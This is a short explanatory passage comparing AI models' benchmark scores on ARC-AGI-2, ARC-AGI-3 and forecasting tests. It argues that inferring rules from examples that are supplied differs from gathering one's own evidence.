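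Even benchmarks from the same designers can show very different gaps between the same two models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize, they scored 72.44% and 2.55% respectively. Different harnesses may account for part of the gap, but the tasks also differ. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles give the solver all the information at once, while ARC-AGI-3 games require it to find the information, remember it and decide what to try next. A model that can infer a rule from examples it is given may still be bad at choosing its own examples.

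Two predictive tests gave similarly conflicting results in the spring of 2026. The combined forecasts of ten bots were statistically tied with those of professional forecasters, while the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. The bots had news searches, software that their developers had refined, and past events that were a good guide to the next few months. The models playing the games had no special software and no relevant past events to draw on. Both tests require accurate prediction, but a forecaster can succeed by using what people already know, whereas a player in an unfamiliar game must first produce the evidence.
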